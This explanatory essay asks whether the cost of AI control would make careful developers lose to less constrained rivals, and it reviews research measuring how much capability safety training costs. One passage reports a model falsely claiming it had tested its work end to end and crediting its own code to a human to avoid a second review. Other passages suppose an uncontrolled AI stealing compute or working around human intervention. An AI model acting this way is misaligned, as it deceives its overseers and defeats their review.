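# Would controlled superintelligence lose to less constrained rivals?

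## What does the claim say, and how is the cost of control measured?

Researchers in AI safety have long argued over whether anyone can keep very capable AI systems under control and still compete with those who do not. Human oversight, limits on what an AI system may do, and its willingness to accept correction can all make it slower, weaker or more expensive. A developer, state or AI that drops these constraints may then gain an advantage over everyone who keeps them. Some people conclude that superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, can stay under control only if nobody is able to run an uncontrolled one.

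In an invented example with the same structure, two software companies run the same model as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Each job takes the agent ten minutes. The first company lets the agent put its changes straight into the product. The second makes it wait for an engineer to read and approve each change, which takes fifty minutes on average, most of it queueing. When each job builds on the one before, the first company finishes six jobs an hour and the second finishes one. The second company can run many agents at once on unrelated jobs, but then it needs more engineers to review their work.

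In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed something close to the cautious company's rule. An AI would have to ask a human before taking any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. The human would have to understand the reasons, not just click "okay", so the AI might need to teach the background first and even set a quiz. Schulman expected "a lot of pressure to get rid of this" because it would slow things down, and he expected companies run by AIs to operate much faster than companies run by people. But he thought the most serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to keep AIs out of work they ought to be allowed to do.

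### The argument in four premises

Getting from two software companies to superintelligence takes several steps, and it helps to write them down separately.

1. Control costs something. A system that humans can watch, limit, correct and stop is slower, weaker or dearer than the same system without those constraints.
2. The cost lasts, or grows, as systems become more capable.
3. In competition the cost becomes lost influence: fewer customers, less money, less military power, and in the end less say over the future.
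4. Nothing else makes up for the loss. A lead over the rival does not, nor do defences against it, nor do common rules that bind everyone.

If all four hold, the careful actor falls behind, and the only remedy left is to prevent less constrained rivals from existing. That points towards what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. *The Three Filters* (2026), an online essay sceptical of most plans for surviving superintelligence, offers little reassurance about this remedy, since it describes a "nightmare singleton" as one of the outcomes to fear.

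The conclusion that the careful must stop *every* uncontrolled rival also assumes that a single rival, even one that starts small, could outgrow all the careful actors together. The premises do not quite support this. A tiny competitor that skips safety checks would not obviously overtake a large firm that loses a few per cent of its speed to them.

Each premise depends on different evidence. Whether control creates any disadvantage depends on how much capability safety measures take from today's models, whether a safer system can also be more useful, and how much is lost by keeping humans in the loop. A separate question is whether the careful actor's handicap, meaning its total disadvantage from all its safety measures, grows with capability. Without an answer, nobody can extrapolate from measurements on current models to superintelligence.

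Whether the cost of control leads to lost influence depends on how large the handicap must be before the careful actor falls behind, and on why developers keep or drop constraints that their rivals lack. The claim that nothing compensates for the handicap depends on what a careful majority can do against a less constrained rival. One hope is strategy-stealing, the assumption that a careful group with equal resources can match any influence-seeking strategy of an uncontrolled AI. What happened when careful developers slowed down is also relevant to the claim.

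There is fairly wide agreement that control can have costs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, accepts that oversight can impose significant costs on AI agents and undermine their core value, the ability to work autonomously. People disagree about how large those costs are and what follows from them.

### What counts as control

In this argument, oversight means human or automated checking of what an AI system does, before or after it acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk uses be able to spot anomalies, resist their own tendency to trust the machine, and disregard or reverse its outputs.

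*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines "control" more narrowly, as operational measures taken before or during a system's work to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for measures taken after the fact or at the policy level to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. "Supervision" covers both control and oversight.

The broad sense suits a discussion of competition better, since a developer pays for checks whether they come before or after an action. But the timing that Manheim and Homewood insist on affects how much the checks slow the developer down. Approval before an action delays every action that needs it, while review afterwards delays almost nothing but cannot prevent a harm that has already happened.

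Mitchell and her co-authors write that users who must approve one agent request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Such approvals cost little because nobody is really checking, so a low measured cost can come from an efficient check or an inattentive one. Comparing the costs of two safety measures therefore makes sense only if they provide about the same degree of control.

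Corrigibility is a disposition in the AI system itself to accept correction, retraining and shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following the instructions of a human overseer without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The second condition matters because a system could obey every order and still talk its overseer into giving the orders it prefers. Carey and Everitt formalise one variant, shutdown instructability, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserved human autonomy and no harm to the user.

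Most approaches to corrigibility add it as a constraint on some larger aim, such as making the world better. The alignment researcher Max Harms argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the larger aim then gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. He wants to train systems whose only objective is deference to human control.

For the competition argument, this choice changes where the cost of control comes from. Oversight takes time and staff. Corrigibility leads to worse results whenever the human's instruction is worse than what the AI would have done unprompted, and this would happen most often with a system whose sole objective is deference. The gap between the instruction and the AI's own choice would presumably widen as the AI becomes a better judge than its overseer, which is the intuition behind the premise that the cost of control grows.

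### Who the rival is

"Less constrained rival" covers three quite different competitors, and the four premises do not apply to them equally well.

A careless developer is a company that sells similar models but skips some of the checks. It saves reviewers' wages and waiting time, but customers can leave after an accident, courts can award damages, and a regulator can require the skipped checks. Of the three competitors, it is the easiest to bring under common rules, so the claim that nothing compensates for the handicap is weakest here.

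A state that removes checks has no regulator above it. It can order its laboratories to put speed first, pay for the compute, and connect the resulting system to its army and intelligence services. Other states can restrain it only through treaties, inspections and deterrence, which are slower and less certain than domestic law. But the state has its own reason for restraint, because a system powerful enough to overwhelm foreign armies would also threaten the government that built it if that government lost control of it.

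An AI acting outside human control does not wait for approval, so it avoids the careful actor's handicap entirely. Penalties aimed at companies or governments would not obviously deter it. But it may start with no legal property or data centres, and may have to hide or steal the computing power it uses. For this rival, the argument depends less on the size of its advantage than on how long it would need to catch up from a small start.

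### The alignment tax

The cost of control is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by markovial and Dakara, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it do what people want), compared with building an unaligned alternative. The entry notes that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, because the cost may be developer time, extra computing power or lost performance as well as money. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Nearly everyone expects the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

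Writers worried about the cost of control before "alignment tax" became the settled term for it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with broadly human-level abilities.) Yudkowsky compared a careful project in a hurry with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and computing power. He expected the careful project to need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He argued mostly by analogy with space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, which all take much longer to build than versions that may fail. He offered no measurements of AI systems, and in 2017 there was little to measure.

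According to markovial and Dakara, Paul Christiano, another early alignment researcher, distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it, which takes the will to hold back a system until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds more alignable. According to the competition argument, those who pay the tax will lose, and the tax will not fall to zero.

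By the end of 2021 researchers were running experiments. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic ran the same tests on language models of very different sizes, with and without a text of about 4,600 words placed before each task. The text contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

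On two sets of Python programming problems, the friendly preface made the smaller models markedly worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a language benchmark, it lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. Askell and her colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance. Their warning is apt, because a friendly preface is about the lightest intervention there is, and it gives humans no new power to stop or correct a model.

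### Three taxes and one conversion

Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post written soon after ChatGPT's release.

A performance tax is a loss of ability, meaning that the aligned model scores lower on some task than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate its answers. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost does not depend on the model's size, so it is a smaller fraction of the cost of developing a bigger model.

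A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having an aligned one. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months, and by the time of the post OpenAI could do the same work in three because it could reuse data and code. Leike was not much reassured by this trend. He wrote that more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, and that practice with the old ones will not shorten the delay.

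Control hurts the cautious company in the opening example mostly by delaying every action after deployment. Leike does not list delay as a separate, fourth category, but it could count as lost performance because it reduces speed.

Leike converts a loss of quality into computing power so that it can be compared with a sum of money. The tax is the percentage of extra computation the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to match the unaligned model's performance. A common way to use the extra computation is best-of-n, which means running the model n times on the same task and keeping the best answer. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%.

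In Leike's other example, the model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks. The tax is 30%, because the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computation. Leike multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the model would have run once on those tasks anyway. In general, using best-of-n on a fraction f of tasks adds f × (n − 1) times the original computation.

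The conversion is useful because a difference in scores can be badly misleading. Suppose an unaligned model solves 60% of a set of tasks and an aligned one solves 50%, repeated attempts succeed independently, and a checker always recognises a correct answer. A second attempt raises the aligned model's chance on a task from 50% to 75%, so giving a second attempt to a random 40% of the tasks closes the gap, and the tax is 40%. On harder tasks, where the unaligned model solves 20% and the aligned one 10%, the gap is again ten points. But two attempts at every task reach only 19%, so some tasks need a third, and the tax is about 112%.

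Both assumptions are generous. If the aligned model refuses a kind of task, it will refuse on every attempt, and no quantity of computation buys the performance back. Checkers are imperfect as well, particularly on work that humans struggle to judge. Nor can computation buy back the fifty minutes in which an engineer reads a change. Leike's percentage therefore fits a model that has become slightly worse at something. It fits badly where the constraint is a prohibition or a person. (Some later work defines the tax geometrically instead, in order to ask how it changes with capability.)

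### What the careful actor competes on

How much tax a developer can bear depends on the kind of competition it faces. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He added that this was only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

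Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for alignment research, which doesn't compete for customers. Suppose AI systems do the alignment work for a new model, and that work would take 1% of the model's development cost without the tax. A 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, which a developer could still afford. Delay remains dangerous, because alignment research that arrives after the capable model is of little use.

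Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier made a more general version of this point. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready about as soon. Leike's taxes correspond loosely to these categories. Lost performance becomes a cost when the developer makes up for it with more computation, and a time-to-deployment tax makes a system less date-competitive.

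Kokotajlo then sketched three futures, without claiming that they were the likeliest, to show that a different kind of competitiveness decides each:

- One project's AI improves explosively and gives its owner a decisive advantage. The date decides nearly everything. A project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price, but 100 days late, loses.
- Billions of AI agents slowly come to dominate the economy over several decades, and no one holds most of the power. Cost and performance decide, and the date hardly matters.
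- Powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, mostly by propaganda and alliance-building. The quality of their AI advisers decides, and cheapness matters much less.

The same safety measure can be ruinous in one of these futures and hardly a disadvantage in another. Kokotajlo gives the example of an AI designed to avoid large effects on the world. He suspected that it would do well enough in the slow economic contest but very badly among the factions, whose advisers are useless unless they have large effects. Waiting for human approval could likewise be fatal in a race over months, but it might hardly affect a business that sells carefully checked work.

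Kokotajlo drew these distinctions while thinking about the same worry that underlies the claim about superintelligence, which is that if aligned AIs compete with unaligned ones, at least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that the aligned ones won't. He thought the worry was more serious the more intense the competition over cost and performance. But he also thought it plausible that cutting corners gains little, in which case only extremely intense competition would penalize AIs for not cutting them.

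A contest decided early leaves less time for everything humans value to be squeezed out, but one decided very early leaves no time for alignment. Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for something in between, a race in which the date matters moderately.

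## How much capability do safety measures cost today's models?

Every version of the competition argument assumes that control brings some disadvantage. Today's models offer a partial test, because developers already constrain them. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or attach a second system that blocks some requests and answers. Most measurements are of refusal training, and the losses range from nothing detectable to about two-thirds of a model's reasoning score.

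### What models forget in safety training

A language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. Both steps adjust the same parameters, so a model can lose old abilities while learning new behaviour. OpenAI noticed this in InstructGPT, which did worse than the original model on some translation and question-answering tests.

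The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied a simple form of RLHF to OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model was trained on the chosen answers.

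As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then got worse too. The researchers tried several remedies, such as stopping training early or penalising large changes to the parameters. Each one preserved some abilities but achieved a lower reward.

The best compromise came from one of the simplest methods, in which Lin and colleagues set every parameter between its values before and after RLHF. A refined version, which used a different mix for different layers, raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, an already aligned model, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, without making its answers less popular with the judge. These gains are relative to the aligned model, so they don't show how the result compared with the model before alignment. Lin and colleagues acknowledged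 that some of the tax remained.

By 2025 attention had moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked examples of reasoning. They fine-tuned it separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests and safe responses, making five passes through the data. In DirectRefusal, each request is paired with a short, fixed piece of "thinking" and a flat refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, long reasoning precedes each response.

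They then tested the models on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and MATH500. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and counted its harmful answers. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
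| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable, but also much more likely to comply with harmful requests. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers in only ten minutes on eight processors, but it reduced the model's ability by more than reasoning training had increased it. SafeChain lowered scores by seven points on average and removed about half of the harmful answers.

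Leike's conversion into computing power shows the difference between the datasets more clearly. If we again assume that attempts are independent and that a checker always recognises a correct answer, the model trained on SafeChain would need 38% more computation to get back to 91.6% on MATH500. The model trained on DirectRefusal would need about 277% more, or nearly four attempts at every problem. The DirectRefusal estimate is optimistic, because a model that no longer reasons carefully will probably fail the same hard problems repeatedly.

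Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Their results on two other reasoning models, built from the same Qwen model, make this doubtful. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points. But SafeChain lowered the score of one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only one point while cutting harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of the other, LIMO-32B, by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. There is therefore no fixed ratio between reasoning lost and safety gained, and a better method might achieve the same safety with a smaller loss.

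### Repairing the training data

The training data may be one reason safety training reduces capability. Researchers usually take safe answers from another model, so the model in training has to imitate that model's style as well as learn to refuse. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model restate each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words, then trained it on the restatements, using the original text wherever a restatement rambled or commented on the task.

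Before safety training, s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the average to 18.5%, while training on a restated version lowered it only to 48.7%. With R1-ACT, a dataset in which the model first works out what a request means and how harmful it is, the average was 21.1% for the original and 42.3% for the restated version. Restating helped much less with STAR-1, whose long refusals reason from a written safety policy, raising the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

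The trick recovered a good deal of the lost capability but still left losses of 9 to 15 points. Safety hardly changed, though the average safety score on DirectRefusal fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If they are right, much of the damage in these experiments may come from training on hundreds of examples the model didn't need.

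Other researchers have turned to safety data that contains reasoning. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes both SafeChain and STAR-1 as preserving reasoning ability, but Huang's model lost seven points after training on SafeChain and Xie's lost seventeen after training on STAR-1. Differences between the models may explain most of the conflict. SafeChain's data came from a DeepSeek model, and the model it barely harmed had learned to reason from DeepSeek, as the foreign-style explanation predicts.

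The form of the reasoning also seems to matter. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), the model follows the same three steps for harmful and harmless requests. For two of those steps, removing the step lowered the model's reasoning scores. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) moves the safety decision ahead of the reasoning. A small classifier learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the reasoning model is then trained until its internal activity carries the same signal before it starts to reason. It can then reject a harmful request immediately and reason as usual about everything else. Its reported reasoning scores are comparable to the original model's.

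*SAVeR²* (2026) keeps the reasoning but adds reinforcement learning, with rewards a program can verify and training examples of moderate difficulty. It also claims better safety without loss of general ability. It sets the safety tax at zero whenever reasoning performance doesn't drop, so a safety measure that improves reasoning counts the same as one that has no effect on it.

### Changing less of the model

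Even DirectRefusal, the most destructive dataset in these experiments, does little harm if the training can change only a small part of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same data with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper. Each layer of a model contains large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number. LoRA freezes the matrix *W* and adds a correction to it:

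W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank *r* is the number of independent directions in which the layer may change. A rank of 1 was enough to produce safe behaviour. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity largely determine whether it refuses a request. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 14 billion parameters changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. They suspect that nearly all of this change had nothing to do with refusal and that it damaged reasoning.

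LoRA made three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did, and their reasoning performance in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original. It fell slightly for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, and it improved for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Their mathematical analysis explains when this should work, in a simplified setting where both the old ability and the new habit are linear maps. Call the intrinsic dimension of a task the number of directions over which its solution is spread. Let C be the error of a system that always outputs zero. Then, if LoRA has at least as many directions as the new habit needs,

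error on the old ability ≤ C × (spare directions) ÷ (intrinsic dimension of the old ability)

plus a term that vanishes in the limit they study. Suppose LoRA has one direction too many. If the old ability is spread over about 118 directions, the error is at most about 0.8% of C. At 15.5 directions the limit is 6.5%, and at 1.2 directions it is 83%, which is hardly a guarantee at all. A complicated ability such as reasoning can survive a careless correction, while a simple one may not. The prediction held up when they used LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. There LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability.

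Two years earlier, Lin and colleagues had also tried LoRA and found that it preserved their model's abilities only by lowering its reward. That may be because RLHF was training the model to be helpful in general, which is probably more complicated than training it to refuse.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow the model to change a great deal, but only in directions that its other abilities don't use. They feed the model 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and programming, and record the input that each layer receives. Put these inputs side by side in a matrix *K*. The layer's output is then *WK*. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, the new output is

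(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

When ΔK = 0, the layer treats all the recorded inputs exactly as before. Such a Δ lies in the (left) null space of *K*. At each training step, the method computes a weight update to improve safety, removes the part that would change how the layer treats the recorded inputs, and applies the rest. Niu and her colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind doesn't worsen the safety objective. In practice the recorded inputs use every direction at least a little, so the method treats a direction as free if those inputs use it very little.

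On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method cut the success rate of harmful requests in the HarmBench test from 13.8% to 0.5%. On seven tests of general ability, no score fell by more than 0.04 points, and the score on olympiad problems rose from 37.8% to 39.0%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the largest loss in ability was 2.9 points, on a test of following instructions. An older method, SafeRLHF, lowered the Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark from 74.8% to 44.6% and made the model less safe on HarmBench.

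The protection is limited by which inputs are recorded. Recording a mixture of subjects preserved general ability better than recording any single subject, which suggests that an ability that wasn't sampled could still suffer. When Niu and colleagues recorded more inputs, general ability improved but safety got worse, because fewer directions remained free. The remaining trade-off is still far smaller than the one Huang and colleagues found. But both of Niu's models had already been safety-trained by their makers, so the experiment measures how much ability is lost in making a fairly safe model safer. Huang's model initially gave harmful answers 60% of the time, so there was more to fix.

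All of these repairs can be described geometrically. If a model represents "safe" and "capable" as directions, *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the square of their overlap. Averaging, low-rank tuning and null-space projection are different ways to move the model towards safety while avoiding the part of that direction it shares with capability.

Claims of a near-zero safety tax come mostly from researchers who designed the method they are reporting on. They test it on a handful of benchmarks, and mostly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading commercial systems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that earlier repairs still left a slight one. But different methods have now cut a loss of tens of points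 to a few points or less, which would be hard to explain if refusing harmful requests and reasoning well were in conflict. The large losses look more like the result of crude training than something even careful developers can't avoid.

### Checking requests and answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a classifier, a separate AI system that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it detects a forbidden subject. The classifier uses extra computation on every exchange and sometimes blocks a harmless one.

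Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that classifiers aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The extra computation is a 23.7% tax in Leike's sense, which would be a serious disadvantage in a market where he thought even 10% might be prohibitive.

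The computation needed for safety classifiers fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system in which a light check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. The system used a fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. The rate of wrongful refusals is presumably lower, since some of those refusals would have been correct. The system needs less computation because nearly all traffic is harmless and gets very little processing.

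These rates are averages over all users, and they depend on how much the classifiers have to cover. A classifier that detects instructions for building a weapon can be narrow, but one that must stop any request that might help an attacker will also block defenders and students, because they ask many of the same questions.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software could use it. Both versions have the same weights and the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The only important difference is how much the classifiers block, so the release is close to a natural experiment on how safeguards affect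 capability.

Fable has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. When one of them triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers in Fable's place, and the user gets a notice.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on pre-release tests, Fable's scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos when its classifiers don't trigger. When they do, Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 and scores about as well as that model. In early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In cyberattack tests with the fallback switched off, Fable made no progress.

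Safety measures therefore take almost no capability from most users, but a whole model generation from a few. Anthropic set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back to Opus 4.8. In its own blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, which gives an idea of what a biologist loses. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, his review of the release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions sends users to the weaker model. A performance loss of less than 5% understates the effect on these users, who are the ones most likely to leave for a less careful supplier.

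Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, even with safeguards that were too broad, and that it would narrow them later. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax in exchange for a lower time tax. A developer can make the same trade with every model, so a single measurement shortly after release probably overstates the lasting loss of capability.

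The safeguards also restrict customers far more than the company. Anthropic staff use Mythos 5 for their own engineering and research, so Fable's classifier against frontier AI development needn't slow the company's work on its next model. A careless rival could win some biologists and security researchers as customers, but it wouldn't do AI research any faster merely because it lacked these classifiers. In a race between developers, research speed may matter more than the lost sales.

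The comparison is limited because Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and chose who could use Mythos. Ordinary customers couldn't choose between the two versions, so the release shows how the safeguards affected scores but not how many customers they drove away. Under a new rule, Anthropic also keeps business customers' traffic from both versions for 30 days, which some companies may mind more than a lower score.

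### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can also remove dangerous text before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filter first ran a quick search for suspicious terms, then examined the matches more closely. It added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

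In a similar experiment, Anthropic researchers filtered text about weapons of mass destruction out of a model's training data. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge, and they reported no significant loss on general tests. Filtering seems to reduce general capability very little, although the safety benefit varies with the filter.

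Filtering may still weaken abilities related to the removed material. A model that has never read about dangerous viruses will presumably be less useful to people who develop vaccines against them, much as Fable is less useful to biologists. Filtering is also harder to reverse than a classifier. Anthropic could sell Fable and Mythos from the same weights by switching classifiers on and off, but a developer that filters its data and wants a knowledgeable version for trusted researchers must train that version separately or supply the missing knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information in their input, for example from a search tool. This makes it practical to supply the missing knowledge to trusted researchers, but it also weakens the protection.

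### What refusal scores leave out

Nearly all measurements so far of how safety measures affect capability have scored safety by the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Refusals protect against misuse by people, but the argument about superintelligence depends on humans being able to watch, correct and stop a system that may be pursuing its own aims. A model that refuses every request for a weapon could still resist correction.

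Mythos 5 shows the gap in a mild form. Anthropic rated its overall level of misaligned behaviour as low, similar to that of Opus 4.8. But the system card describes one case in which the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not, and another in which it tried to attribute its own code to a human to avoid a second review. Anthropic expects Fable's alignment to be similar because it runs on the same weights. The two models therefore differ in their protections against misuse but have roughly the same dispositions, so comparing them can't show how much correcting those dispositions would reduce capability.

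The cheap methods may also owe their success to the simplicity of refusing. LoRA worked at rank 1 because a single direction seems to be enough for refusal. The analysis by Xue and Mirzasoleiman has a second half, which limits how well LoRA can learn the new habit:

error on the new habit ≥ C × (1 − r ÷ intrinsic dimension of the new habit)

If corrigibility, meaning accepting correction in every situation, were spread over ten directions, a rank-1 change would leave at least 90% of the error. A developer could raise the rank to ten, and a complicated ability such as reasoning might tolerate that. But nobody knows how many directions corrigibility takes up, or whether it overlaps with abilities such as planning much more than refusal does. Overlap with planning is a plausible worry, because a system that pursues a goal well has some reason to work around obstacles, which can include human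 intervention.

All the methods that train a model to refuse also depend on someone being able to recognise a good answer. Niu and colleagues took their safety rewards from Llama Guard, a classifier with 12 billion parameters that judges whether a text is harmful, and used it to supervise models of 7 and 8 billion. The classifier was at least as strong as the models it supervised, and its task was easy. Neither condition holds for a system more capable than its overseers, because people may be unable to tell whether a complicated plan or a long piece of code is safe. They would have to spend time checking it, get help from other AI systems that they trust, or forbid the work. Benchmark scores taken before and after safety training don't measure the time, help or lost work this would involve.

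## When is a safer system also more useful?

Some safety measures make a model better at what its users want. Researchers call this a negative alignment tax. Even careless developers have reason to adopt such measures, so the measures don't add to careful developers' disadvantage. If every measure needed to control a superintelligence were like this, the first premise of the competition argument would be false. The best examples come from the training that turned language models into products.

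### The small model that people preferred

OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to predict text, which is different from doing what someone asks. When researchers asked the largest version, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. They had picked the prompt to illustrate this fault.

To fix it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the models' answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They trained GPT-3 first on the written answers and then by RLHF, using the rankings. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

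On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. This held even when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had the examples. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

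The training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest InstructGPT (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% is higher because it also covers staff and research. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

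Leike thought that most customers would prefer InstructGPT to a raw model of similar size, even if the raw model used much more computation per answer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he explains that raw models are hard to use because they aren't trained to help.

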